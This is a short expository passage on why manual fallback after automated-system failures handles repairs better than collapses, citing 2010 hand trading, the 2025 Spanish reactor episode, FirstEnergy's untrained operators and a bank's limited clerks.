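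Manual fallback has worked better for repairs than for stopping a collapse. In 2010, firms that went back to trading by hand could follow only some of their usual shares. Spanish staff had too little time to switch on the reactors in 2025, and FirstEnergy's operators had never practised for such an emergency on a simulator. Drills would improve skill but would not make up for having too few people. A bank that keeps five of its hundred payment clerks can process perhaps 5% of its payments by hand, so it has to decide beforehand which ones.
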